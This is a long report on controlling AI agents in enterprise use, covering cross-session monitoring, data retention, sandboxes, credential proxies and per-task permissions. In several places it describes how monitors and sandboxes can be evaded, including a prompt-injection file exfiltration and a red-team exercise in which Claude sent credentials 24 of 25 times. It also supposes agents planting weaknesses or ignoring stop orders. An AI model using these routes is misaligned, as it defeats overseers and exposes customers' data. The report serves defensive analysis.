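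Stolen credentials are hard to spot for a similar reason. A thief's requests may look like ordinary work until someone compares them with the account owner's usual activity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so a check on any one session would have covered only part of the attack.

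A misbehaving agent could leave a similar trail without an attacker. The agent in the invoice example might plant a weakness in the login code on Monday and use it a week later while working on something else. Each session could pass inspection if reviewed separately.

Monitoring software can connect the two sessions only if someone has kept last week's request to compare with today's. Under zero data retention, the host hasn't kept it. A partial solution is to keep only the requests that a classifier flags, as Bedrock does for most OpenAI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says it retains flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis, though eligible customers can ask for full zero retention. Keeping only flagged requests protects the privacy of most conversations, but the later analysis can't compare requests that no classifier flagged.

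### The 30-day rule

To monitor its strongest models across sessions, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for its Covered Models since 9 June 2026. The category began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies on every platform, including the cloud companies' services.

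The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, which had to give it up wherever they wanted to use the new models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or for users of other Claude models.

Anthropic bars its staff by default from reading retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

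The change was larger for Bedrock customers, because Bedrock had previously kept their content from the model's developer. In June, Bedrock introduced the provider_data_share setting, which let it retain traffic and share it with the developer. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* lists this as the only mode in which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would run. Accounts with a stricter setting received an error. AWS warned in its launch post that after opting in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary."

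Securosis, a security research firm, objected that Bedrock, previously a neutral broker between customer and developer, "is now a passthrough." InfoQ (2026) noted that Anthropic had signalled that this would be the new normal rather than an exception. When Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June under a US export-control directive, InfoQ advised teams that had opted in during those three days to restore their old setting.

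Regulated companies had more specific objections. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy rules. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a milder, more detailed account. Customers told Anthropic that if a new company held their data, they would have to notify their own clients and update contracts. Many also work under rules that limit who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and those rules would not allow a reviewer at Anthropic to see them.

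### How the rule changed

OpenAI was the first to respond, previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a way to find patterns across interactions without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the preview with Anthropic's data-logging requirement, but both companies say they need context over time to detect some risks.

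On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which keeps the monitoring but lets customers store the records. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including a group of the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. On Bedrock this concession runs until 31 December 2026, and AWS limits it to internal use.

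The concession is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the rule. Anthropic had argued that some serious attacks are visible only in stored traffic, and then offered some customers up to four months without stored traffic. Its real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, and it can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. Large banks are also unlikely to attack deliberately, but they are attractive targets for credential theft, and their agents are as likely to misbehave as anyone else's.

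Bedrock also changed its terms. By September it had replaced provider_data_share with aws_review, a mode in which AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and AWS staff may review what classifiers flag. The November version of AWS's *Data retention* calls the older mode "legacy" and says that Bedrock now shares no content with model providers. So Anthropic's rule still applies on Bedrock, but AWS does the monitoring that the rule was meant to enable.

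Thirty-day retention remains the default for every Covered Model, including Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. Headlines saying Anthropic had dropped the requirement therefore overstated the change. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Customers must apply for EFS, which opened in public beta in late November, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying doesn't guarantee access.

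### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

Suppose a bank has joined the beta and its coding agent calls Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock. The request-level classifiers still check each call. The prompt and response then go into storage in the bank's own cloud account. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete.

The bank encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs each access. Anthropic describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so two companies with EFS may have different arrangements.

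Monitoring software then analyses a rolling window of the stored traffic. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates this software and all the data stays in its environment. The software can read the conversations, but no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can.

When the software detects a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects the report from storage or through an API (a connection between programs) and can add it to the system that gathers the bank's other security alerts. The team then investigates, using the conversations in its own storage, and decides what to do.

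The bank can disable the account, replace a stolen key or stop the agent. The host can still refuse to provide the model. On Bedrock, AWS may ask a customer about a suspected violation and suspend the customer's access if it doesn't reply. It is less clear when Anthropic would act on a Safety Case, since the flags go to the customer.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. At launch, the beta covered Anthropic's own Claude Platform, the AWS version of that platform, Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned.

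### Private Safety Processing, step by step

Similarly, with OpenAI's zero data retention, the customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both cases, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.

The main difference comes after a detection, when the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives a limited signal with the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to take enforcement action, such as restricting an account, but its staff can't open the conversation to check whether the alert is right. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and choose to share the relevant content.

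| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's (in development) |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it takes that option | Customer, for content that OpenAI stores |
| What reads the records | Automated monitoring by Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI's automated systems |
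| What the customer receives | Safety Case without prompts or responses | Full alert |
| What the developer receives | No routine copy of the flag described | Category and severity |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer | Customer; OpenAI sees content only if the customer shares it |
| Who can act | Customer; host can restrict access | Customer; OpenAI can enforce on the signal |
| Status | Public beta since November 2026 | With early customers in August 2026 |

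OpenAI's signal matters most for behavior that appears at many customers at once. Suppose 100 customers each get an average of ten alerts a month about agents that ignored an instruction to stop, and a model update raises this to 15. Random monthly counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so each customer would expect swings of about three and could easily dismiss 15 as a bad month. OpenAI's total would rise from 1,000 to 1,500, far more than the swing of about 32 expected by chance. OpenAI would know, without reading any conversations, that something had changed.

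Anthropic could do the same if it received counts of Safety Cases, but its September announcement doesn't describe any arrangement for this. For traffic through Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so it would have to send Anthropic the counts. Otherwise, each cloud company could notice a pattern among its own customers, but nobody would be well placed to notice one across several clouds.

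Neither company has published enough to show how well its system works. Anthropic mentions a rolling window of traffic but doesn't give its length. An attacker who spaced requests further apart than the window would be harder to catch. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and doesn't explain what happens if a customer deletes its records early or blocks the monitor's access to the keys. The system would fail open if the host kept serving the model when the monitor had nothing to read, and fail closed if the host refused to serve it.

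OpenAI planned to begin its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether the paper has appeared. The preview doesn't explain how OpenAI's software reads content encrypted with the customer's keys, or how the customer can confirm that this software sends out only a category and a severity. One possible way to confirm this is remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a distant machine is running.

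### The cost of moving review to the customer

Under both systems, the customer has to investigate the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company now has to staff its own alert queue.

If a company's agents ran one million sessions a month and its monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the monitor would produce 1,000 false alarms a month. These figures are invented because neither company has published its own. Reviewing the alarms at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly one employee's full working month. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would need about ten people.

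Serious incidents should be much rarer than false alarms. If ten of the million sessions involved real misbehavior and the monitor caught eight, reviewers would have to check 1,008 flags to find them. That is 126 flags, or 21 hours of work, for each real incident. Most reviewers would spend whole days finding nothing, and they might become less attentive.

Ten minutes per flag may also be too little, because a Safety Case doesn't contain the conversation. The reviewer has to find it in storage, read it and perhaps question the employee who started the session. At 20 minutes per flag, the total doubles to about 333 hours.

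Agents also run at night and on weekends. Keeping a reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even if there are only enough flags to occupy one. A company with one reviewer could leave a flag unreviewed from Friday evening until Monday morning.

Smaller customers get fewer flags but also have less expertise. A firm with 10,000 sessions a month would get ten false alarms a month, which would take less than two hours to review. But its reviewer would hardly ever see a real incident and might not recognise one. Anthropic's reviewers would gain experience much faster because they would see flags from many companies, and that advantage is lost when review moves to the customer.

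The customer has a large advantage because its staff know what the agent was supposed to be doing. Commands that search for weaknesses in a payment system look alarming to an outsider, but the customer's security team may know at once that a colleague ordered the test. The customer can also compare the conversation with records from its own machines, if it has turned logging on. Neither developer can do that from the model's traffic alone.

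### Watching for misuse and watching the agent

The September announcement of EFS gives both misuse and "autonomous misbehavior" as reasons for monitoring. The signals it names are work on cyberattacks or biological weapons and evidence of compromised credentials, which mostly concern people who misuse the model. A control protocol also has to catch a model that misbehaves when its user is honest.

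An agent that breaks into a database leaves much the same commands in the record whether a criminal told it to or it acted unprompted. Pogorelec's account of the beta gives the example of agents that go beyond their users' intentions by exploiting software flaws to get into internal databases or outside systems. A monitor that looks for cyberattacks could catch that kind of misbehavior without establishing who intended it.

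Less obvious failures are harder to detect. If the invoice agent leaves a subtle weakness in the login code, the record contains an ordinary patch with a bad line in it, and no stolen password or attack on another system. Finding that line requires knowing the task and understanding the code, which is different from recognising a hacking attempt. Nothing Anthropic has published about EFS suggests that it checks code in this way.

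OpenAI names a signal that is directly about control, an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. The conversation can show this clearly when more tool requests follow the instruction, but whether it does largely depends on how the person tried to stop the agent. If a developer types "stop" and the agent loop passes that on, the record will include it. If the developer closes the program while a script is still running, the model's host sees only that the requests have ended.

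This kind of monitoring can only audit what has already happened. AWS describes its analysis of stored traffic as "offline", meaning it runs separately from the live request. Someone can use the results to block the next request or shut down an account, which may limit a long attack but won't stop a single command from deleting a database.

The records also need protection from the agent they describe. If they are stored in the customer's cloud account, a coding agent with broad permissions over that account might be able to delete them or change the rule that sends new ones there. The customer can prevent this by storing them in a separate account that the agent can't access. The customer didn't need to do this when the developer stored the records.

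### What the host sees of a customer-run agent

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a developer's laptop and calls a hosted model. The model responds with a command for the loop to run, which would copy a file. The host sees the text of that command. The loop may then run it, prompt the developer for permission, or refuse because of a managed setting. The host learns what happened only if the loop includes the result in its next request, and even then the host has only the result as the loop reported it.

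A single command can also hide a lot of activity. If the agent asks to run a program called "update_invoices", that program might read two files or 2,000, contact an outside server, and return the word "done". The host can inspect the program's code if the model wrote it earlier in the conversation, but if the program was already on the customer's machine, the host sees only its name and output.

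The loop also controls what the model receives. To save space, it may cut a long result down to a few lines or replace old messages with a summary. These changes are normal and not meant to deceive, but they can leave something the agent did out of the host's record of the session. A customer that wanted to mislead the monitor could also send false results.

A split deployment removes the doubt about the loop, but the developer still can't check what the customer's machine did between a tool call and its result. Only a fully hosted deployment gives the developer records of both the conversation and the environment where the tools ran.

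If an integrator, such as a software company, serves 500 business clients through one account, the host may be unable to tell which client's agent made a request unless the integrator labels it. The host could then mistake unrelated sessions from different companies for one strange pattern, or miss a real pattern among them. Anthropic says it is working to support other companies' products that serve eligible EFS customers, so the arrangements for integrators are still developing.

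A developer also misses activity when the customer uses another developer's models. An employee might use Claude for one part of a task and Codex for another, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have a record of the whole task. Again, only the customer could combine the two records and see nearly all of it.

### The privacy objection and the developers' reply

Customers can object to retention even if they trust Anthropic. If Anthropic keeps a second copy of a bank's conversations, thieves could steal that copy and courts could demand it. A law firm still owes its clients confidentiality when the outside reader has good intentions. AWS customers could add that they chose Bedrock partly because their data stayed there, and that Anthropic changed this for the models they most wanted.

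Anthropic replied that retention protects customers as well as the public. Stolen credentials harm the company they belong to, which may not notice the theft without help. Anthropic also said that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and that it introduced the rule only for safety. Its limits on human access support this, though customers could not verify most of them.

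Both sides were largely right, and the new designs reflect that. A monitor has to read the traffic, but its developer doesn't have to keep the traffic. For a customer worried about outsiders and misbehaving agents, EFS seems better than the June rule because it offers similar detection and the people who review the flags know the business.

The developer and the public give up more. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could examine a flagged conversation even against the customer's wishes. Under EFS, the customer reviews evidence about its own staff, and a dishonest manager could close a Safety Case without telling anyone. OpenAI's signal keeps some outside pressure on the customer, but a category and a severity are weak grounds for cutting off a hospital or a bank. Both companies rely partly on choosing trustworthy customers in advance, which doesn't help when a trusted customer's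 agents go wrong unnoticed.

Some customers want to host the model as well as the records. On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that regulated companies can run Claude inside their own data centres through the AWS AI Factories service. Request-level filters can run there with the model. Cross-session monitoring can too, if the software runs beside the stored records, but it will miss patterns that span several customers unless each customer lets some signal leave its data centre.

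## Does a sandbox still contain the agent when the customer builds it?

The monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer for stored traffic mostly shows what an agent has already done, while a sandbox limits what the agent can do. Customers are well placed to build a sandbox because they already control the machines and the surrounding network. But they also have to make decisions that the developer used to make, such as which files to put inside, where to keep passwords, and which outside systems the agent can reach.

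### What a sandbox isolates

A sandbox can limit which files, network connections and credentials (such as passwords and access tokens) the agent's code can use, and which other running programs (processes) it can interfere with. The invoice agent's sandbox would hide all other processes from it and allow connections only to the company's code repository.

Containers, virtual machines and operating-system rules can all impose these limits, but they differ in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system that programs go through to open files and network connections.

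A container gives programs their own view of files and processes but normally shares the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the code Claude executes in claude.ai chats runs in a container protected by gVisor, software that handles most kernel requests itself so that few reach the host's kernel. Each container lasts for a single session.

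A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly. Cloudflare lets customers choose whether each agent runs in a microVM or an isolate, which is lighter still and separates pieces of code within one process.

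With operating-system rules, the agent runs on an ordinary computer and the kernel blocks certain actions. Claude Code uses this method on developers' machines. By default, its sandbox lets the agent read files but blocks network connections and writing outside the project folder. The agent can use the developer's real tools, but it may also be able to read a password file elsewhere on the disk.

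| | Container | Virtual machine | Operating-system rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Its own, plus any folders the operator shares | Its own, plus any folders the operator shares | The computer's real files, with limits |
| Processes | Own list, usually a shared kernel | Own list and own kernel | Beside the user's other programs |
| Network | Firewall or proxy | Firewall or proxy | Kernel blocks connections or sends them through a proxy |
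| Credentials | Those the operator puts inside | Those the operator puts inside | Any in readable files, unless blocked |
| Start-up cost | Small | Full boot, less for a microVM | Very small |

Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic's Cowork agent runs its code in a virtual machine, which appears to the laptop as a single opaque process. Corporate customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A customer that builds its own sandbox can put monitoring software inside, although an agent that gained administrator rights there might switch it off.

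Anthropic found that the standard components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, held up well, while parts it had written itself failed, so customers should write as little of the sandbox as they can. But the software developer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard for buyers to know how far to trust them.

### One tool call, from Anthropic to the customer and back

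Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced self-hosted sandboxes in May 2026. They are the main example of a split deployment. Suppose the invoice agent needs to run the program's tests:

1. The company's software starts a session, and Anthropic places it in a work queue.
2. A worker, which is a program on the company's machine, claims the session. It downloads the agent's skills (instructions for particular kinds of task) and its memory stores (notes that last from one session to the next).
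3. On Anthropic's servers, Claude's output requests the test command.
4. The worker runs the command on the company's machine.
5. The worker sends the output back to Anthropic, and the agent loop passes it to Claude, which produces the next request.

The worker makes only outgoing connections, so the company doesn't have to open its network to Anthropic. If no worker is connected, the session waits in the queue. This part of the design is fail-closed, because losing the sandbox stops the agent's commands instead of running them elsewhere. Waiting sessions may start when the workers return, so someone who shuts down the workers in an emergency should also cancel those sessions.

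The name "self-hosted sandbox" can be misleading, because Anthropic supplies the queue and the worker but not the isolation. In Anthropic's quickstart guide, the customer starts the worker directly on a Linux or macOS machine. The agent's commands run there and, according to Anthropic's *Security model*, have the same permissions as the worker process. A customer that follows only the quickstart therefore gives the agent command-line access to that machine without isolation.

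Anthropic advises customers to run the worker without administrator rights, make the system files read-only, and share only the folders the tools need. Anthropic doesn't inspect the sandbox image (the package of software from which the sandbox starts) and could not detect tampering with it.

| | Anthropic | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| See | Each tool request and the result that the worker returns | The same exchange, plus the files, processes and connections behind it |
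| Log | Session history, until the customer deletes it | Whatever it records on the worker, sandbox and network |
| Stop | Further model calls and tool requests | The session, the worker, running processes and network traffic |

The customer is therefore better able to contain the agent than Anthropic is. It can also revoke the key that connects the worker to the queue. Anthropic checks this key on every request, so the worker loses access at its next request.

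When the agent reads a contract on the customer's machines, the text goes to Anthropic as a tool result, and Anthropic stores it in the session history. For this reason, self-hosted sandboxes aren't eligible for zero data retention.

Claude Code has a similar option, and Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* says it is off by default. One machine can serve several sessions, each with its own copy of the source code. Separate copies stop developers' changes from mixing, but a folder on its own isn't a security boundary. A company whose sessions handle material of different sensitivity would need stronger isolation between them.

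### Taking over the agent loop as well

On 12 November, Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers can also run the rest of the service (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). The customer operates the server, a database of session history, and the workers. Only the model stays with Anthropic or a cloud company.

Vonk (2026) points out in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that file contents, command output and web pages still leave the customer's network with each model call. When Anthropic hosts the model, each call also carries session, agent and environment identifiers that the customer can't turn off. Anthropic can use them to attribute usage, but it no longer keeps the session history.

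A customer with a zero-retention agreement can now extend it to these agents, because the customer stores their history in its own database and the agreement covers the model calls. But the customer must keep the software up to date. Owen (2026), in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*, relays a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. If the contract includes that deadline, the customer needs someone on call overnight.

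### Credentials that never enter the sandbox

According to VentureBeat, agents in most production deployments carry their access tokens with them, though the article gives no figures. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company's early design ran generated code in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions. A misbehaving model could do the same without an attacker.

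One remedy is to give the agent a token with very limited permissions. Anthropic thought this relied too heavily on guesses about what a capable model could not do with one, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox.

When an agent uses an MCP tool, its request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the real credential from a vault, calls the outside service, and returns the result. Similarly, the firewall at Vercel, a company that rents out sandboxes, adds the credential as a request leaves the sandbox. The agent never has the credential, so it can't copy it or use it after the session.

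Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, notes that when the customer hosts the sandbox, the proxy covers only MCP tools and "supported API calls". Customers should therefore check how the agent logs in to anything else.

Code repositories are one example. Anthropic can attach a GitHub repository to its own sandboxes and set up access without the agent handling the token. Its service rejects attached repositories in self-hosted environments, so the customer has to arrange access. The quick solution is to put a token in the sandbox, which the design is meant to avoid.

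The worker also needs its own key to take work from the queue and submit results. If the agent's code could read that key, it might claim other sessions' work or return false results to them. Anthropic tells customers to keep the key in a secrets manager and to create separate environments for work that needs different levels of trust, so each key exposes fewer sessions.

Cloud machines can add a less visible risk because many automatically provide credentials to any program that runs on them, so an agent might gain access that nobody meant to give it. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* says that Google's managed sandbox contains no such credentials and instead receives tokens that work only for the folders or skills in the agent's configuration. A customer can build a sandbox that works the same way, but must find and remove the automatic credentials.

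Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents the agent from stealing it but not from misusing it, because the agent can still ask the proxy to do anything the credential's account is allowed to do.

### Network rules, and two ways around a good sandbox

A network rule in the operating system or the firewall covers every program in the sandbox, including ones the agent writes. If the company instead restricts access by giving the agent's web-browsing tool a list of approved sites, an agent with a command line can bypass the list by writing a short program that opens its own connection.

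Self-hosted sandboxes have the same weakness with files. A customer can attach a memory store as read-only, which stops the worker's editing tools from changing it. But the agent can still alter the local copy through the command line, and later tool calls in the session may read the altered version. Anthropic advises customers who can't accept this to remove the command line and any custom tool that writes files.

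Managed Agents can limit each environment to a list of approved hosts. For an agent that repairs failed software builds, Anthropic suggests allowing only the code repository and the site that supplies software packages. When the customer hosts the sandbox, the customer's own firewall has to enforce the list. If nobody writes a firewall rule, the agent can contact anything reachable from the part of the network where the sandbox runs.

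Even a correctly enforced list of allowed destinations can let data out, as Anthropic learned when a third party reported a flaw in Cowork. The agent could read the folder its user had shared and connect to Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. A malicious file in the folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network proxy allowed the transfer because Anthropic's service was on its list.

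Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The check had to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer. Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives the agent access to every function at that address. A code repository site also hosts many users' accounts, so a customer's proxy may need to check which account the agent uses as well as which site it contacts.

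The other case was a controlled exercise in February 2026. A member of Anthropic's security testing team tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 attempts, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

Claude Code had access to the employee's files and to the network. Defences in the model didn't stop the attack, because the instruction came from the user and looked legitimate. Anthropic says only blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials file out of reach could have stopped it. A customer can set both controls on its own machines.

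### Tunnels to older systems

Companies keep much of their most important data in accounting packages, databases and ticketing systems installed long before they had agents. An MCP server is a program that can connect an agent to one of these older systems. It gives the agent named tools, such as "find invoice" or "post entry", and translates each request into commands the system accepts.

If Anthropic runs the agent loop, requests for these tools start outside the company's network. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes a way to let them in without opening the firewall to incoming connections. The customer runs a connector, which opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare's network. Anthropic sends its requests back through that connection to a proxy on the customer's side. The proxy checks that the destination is within an approved range of addresses and passes the request to the right MCP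 server.

The design has three layers of protection. Anthropic and Cloudflare verify each other's identity, which keeps other parties out of the tunnel. A second layer of encryption, which only the customer's proxy can remove, prevents Cloudflare from reading the contents. Finally, each MCP server can use OAuth, a standard for issuing limited access tokens, to control who may use its tools.

The tunnel doesn't log in to the MCP server, so the customer has to set up OAuth. Without OAuth, a server that trusts everything on the internal network might accept any request that comes through the tunnel. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends using OAuth on every server, so that permissions can depend on the individual user, and keeping the range of approved addresses as narrow as possible.

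OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a similar product, in which a program inside the customer's network collects waiting requests over an outgoing connection. Anthropic's tunnels are still a research preview with no promise of uptime, so a company shouldn't rely on them for essential processes yet.

A request through a tunnel goes from Anthropic's agent loop to the MCP server without passing through the sandbox, so the sandbox's firewall can't block it. The customer can instead have its worker offer the MCP server's tools. This keeps the requests on a machine the customer controls, but the tools then run with the worker's permissions.

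The tunnel gives the customer another place to watch the agent and block its access. Anthropic says the connector and proxy logs show how far each request got. Shutting down the connector cuts the agent off from every system behind the tunnel at once, even if the agent is still running.

### An intact sandbox and a damaged ledger

Suppose the company asks its invoice agent to correct one-cent rounding errors that the old software made on 120 invoices. The agent reaches the accounting system through an MCP server, which logs in with an account that finance staff and overnight jobs also use. That account can change any record. The system applies each change immediately, with no preview or undo.

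The agent uses too broad a search condition and changes 12,000 invoices. No sandbox control has failed. The agent's code stayed inside the sandbox, the password stayed in the vault, the request went to an approved server, and the session log records a successful tool call. The ledger's log records the changes only under the shared account, so finance can't easily separate the agent's changes from those its staff made that afternoon.

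Restoring a backup would also delete any correct entries made since the backup ran. If it ran overnight and staff have since entered 200 correct transactions an hour for eight hours, somebody would have to enter all 1,600 again.

The incidents Anthropic has published are leaks rather than damaged ledgers, but in the Cowork flaw, as in the ledger case, the agent used a permitted route to do something nobody had intended to permit.

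The simplest protection is to give the agent a read-only account. The agent could then list corrections for a person or a conventional program to apply. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.

If the agent has to make the changes itself, the company can narrow the tool. The MCP server could accept only an invoice number and a correction of up to five cents, rather than any database command, and limit the agent to 120 corrections per session. The agent could then misstate the ledger by at most $6 per session through this tool. The company could also have the agent work on a copy, which supplies the missing preview and lets someone approve the result.

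Separate accounts would also help by showing which changes the agent made. But some old systems can't support detailed permissions, so the MCP server has to enforce the limits. The company then depends on a program it wrote itself, the kind of component that failed in Cowork, so it should test that program at least as carefully as the sandbox.

### Permissions for each task

The shared account in the ledger example is an extreme case of a common practice, which is to give an agent every permission its role might ever need. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes granting permissions for each task instead. A program outside the agent would issue a credential only if it passed three checks:

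- The agent's department is allowed to hold the permission.
- A classifier predicts from the user's request that the task needs it.
- It doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company.

An engineering agent asked to summarise a page of the company's internal wiki could read the wiki and do nothing else. The agent has no part in deciding its access, so it can't argue for more. Somebody who tampers with the request could still mislead the classifier, but the agent would get at most the permissions its department may hold, minus the forbidden combinations.

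Noyan's July 2026 paper contributes a dataset for training the classifier and testing the whole system, neither of which Noyan has done yet. A language model generated 600 requests from employees in six departments of a fictional software company. It did so without access to the list of 15 possible permissions, so that it wouldn't write requests to fit the list. A separate model call then labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed.

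To check the labels, one expert reviewer independently labelled 60 of the requests, which involved 688 yes-or-no decisions. The reviewer and the model agreed on 97.1% of them. That figure flatters the model, because most tasks need few permissions and two labellers who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. Noyan therefore reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

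Kappa was 0.917, where 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 65% of the decisions. The reviewer then re-examined the 20 disagreements and judged the human label wrong in ten, the model wrong in eight, and neither wrong in two. With the corrected labels, kappa rose to 0.967, and the model got every permission right for 85% of requests. Most of its remaining errors were permissions it wrongly withheld, which would interrupt work but not expose data.

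The sample also gives a rough idea of how much access the method could remove. The 688 decisions cover only permissions that the departments were allowed to hold, or about 11.5 per request. Noyan says a typical task needs two to four, so perfect task-level permissions would remove roughly 65% to 83% of what an agent gets under its department's limits.

The paper's most prominent result is a 93% reduction, from 46 to three, in requests that needed a permission the department wasn't allowed to hold. Noyan achieved this by giving departments more permissions, rewriting the company policy and then generating the data again, so the reduction doesn't mean that agents became safer. The exercise did find realistic work that the original policy had overlooked, and a company could use the same method to test its own rules.

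Synthetic requests also can't show how the system would handle real ones. Employees leave out context that their colleagues already know, and Noyan acknowledges that synthetic messages lack much of this unstated context. One person did all the reviewing and settled the disagreements, and a second reviewer might have reached different answers.

Tasks that grow are harder to handle. An agent investigating a fault may start with a support ticket, then need the source code, and then need to run a program. The classifier reads only the first request, so it would either block the later steps or grant broad access at the start.

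The dataset doesn't cover the ledger problem, because the fictional company never lets agents write to a database and the list of permissions doesn't include it. A customer with an old accounting system would have to add that permission and collect its own examples.

Noyan's observe-only mode would be one way to collect them. The agent keeps its department's full permissions, and the system records every tool call that the stricter rules would have blocked. After a few weeks, the company would know how often those rules would interrupt real work, but its agents would keep their broad access in the meantime.

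## Can trusted editing or human approval work inside a customer's workflow?

A permission covers a whole kind of action, so an agent allowed to edit invoices can also edit ones it shouldn't. Trusted editing and human approval instead check each piece of work before it takes effect. Managers already approve payments and programmers already review each other's code, so a customer might reasonably expect to put agents through the same process.

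### What trusted editing needs

A weaker, more trusted model can correct the invoice agent's patch only if the patch is held before it takes effect. A code repository allows this, because the agent can put its patch on a separate branch that doesn't affect the live program until someone merges it. The old accounting system in the ledger example has no way to hold changes for review, so the company would have to build a queue in front of it.

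The company also needs a second model that it has reason to trust. A weaker model is less able to carry out an elaborate scheme, but it could still have bad intentions, and the company has much less evidence about either model than the model's developer has. Buying the second model from a different developer might reduce the chance that both have the same fault, but the company's code would then go to another outside firm.

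To correct the patch, the editor needs the original request, the surrounding code and probably the test results. Without them, it can't distinguish sabotage from an odd but necessary workaround. Some of that context will be text the strong model wrote, which could mislead the editor.

Finally, someone has to pay for the extra model calls and wait for them to finish. If the invoice agent makes 40 tool calls and the editor takes five seconds on each, editing every call adds 200 seconds to the task. Editing only the finished patch adds five seconds, but every command the agent runs before then takes effect unedited.

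None of the enterprise platforms described so far documents a feature that provides all four. A customer that runs its own agent loop could build one, most easily for code. In a split deployment, the customer's worker could pass each command to an editor before running it. Claude would then receive the result of a command that differs from the one in its history, which might confuse the rest of the session. In a fully hosted deployment, the developer would have to add the editing step.

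Four existing safeguards do part of the job:

| | When it acts | What it can do | What editing would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | When a classifier flags a request or answer | Replace the strong model | Correction of work that no classifier flags |
| Automated review | Before a tool call | Allow or block | A corrected version of the action |
| Code review | Before code goes live | Comment, reject or rewrite | A trusted correction to every patch |
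| Human approval | Before an action | Allow or deny | A corrected version of the action |

### A weaker model that takes over

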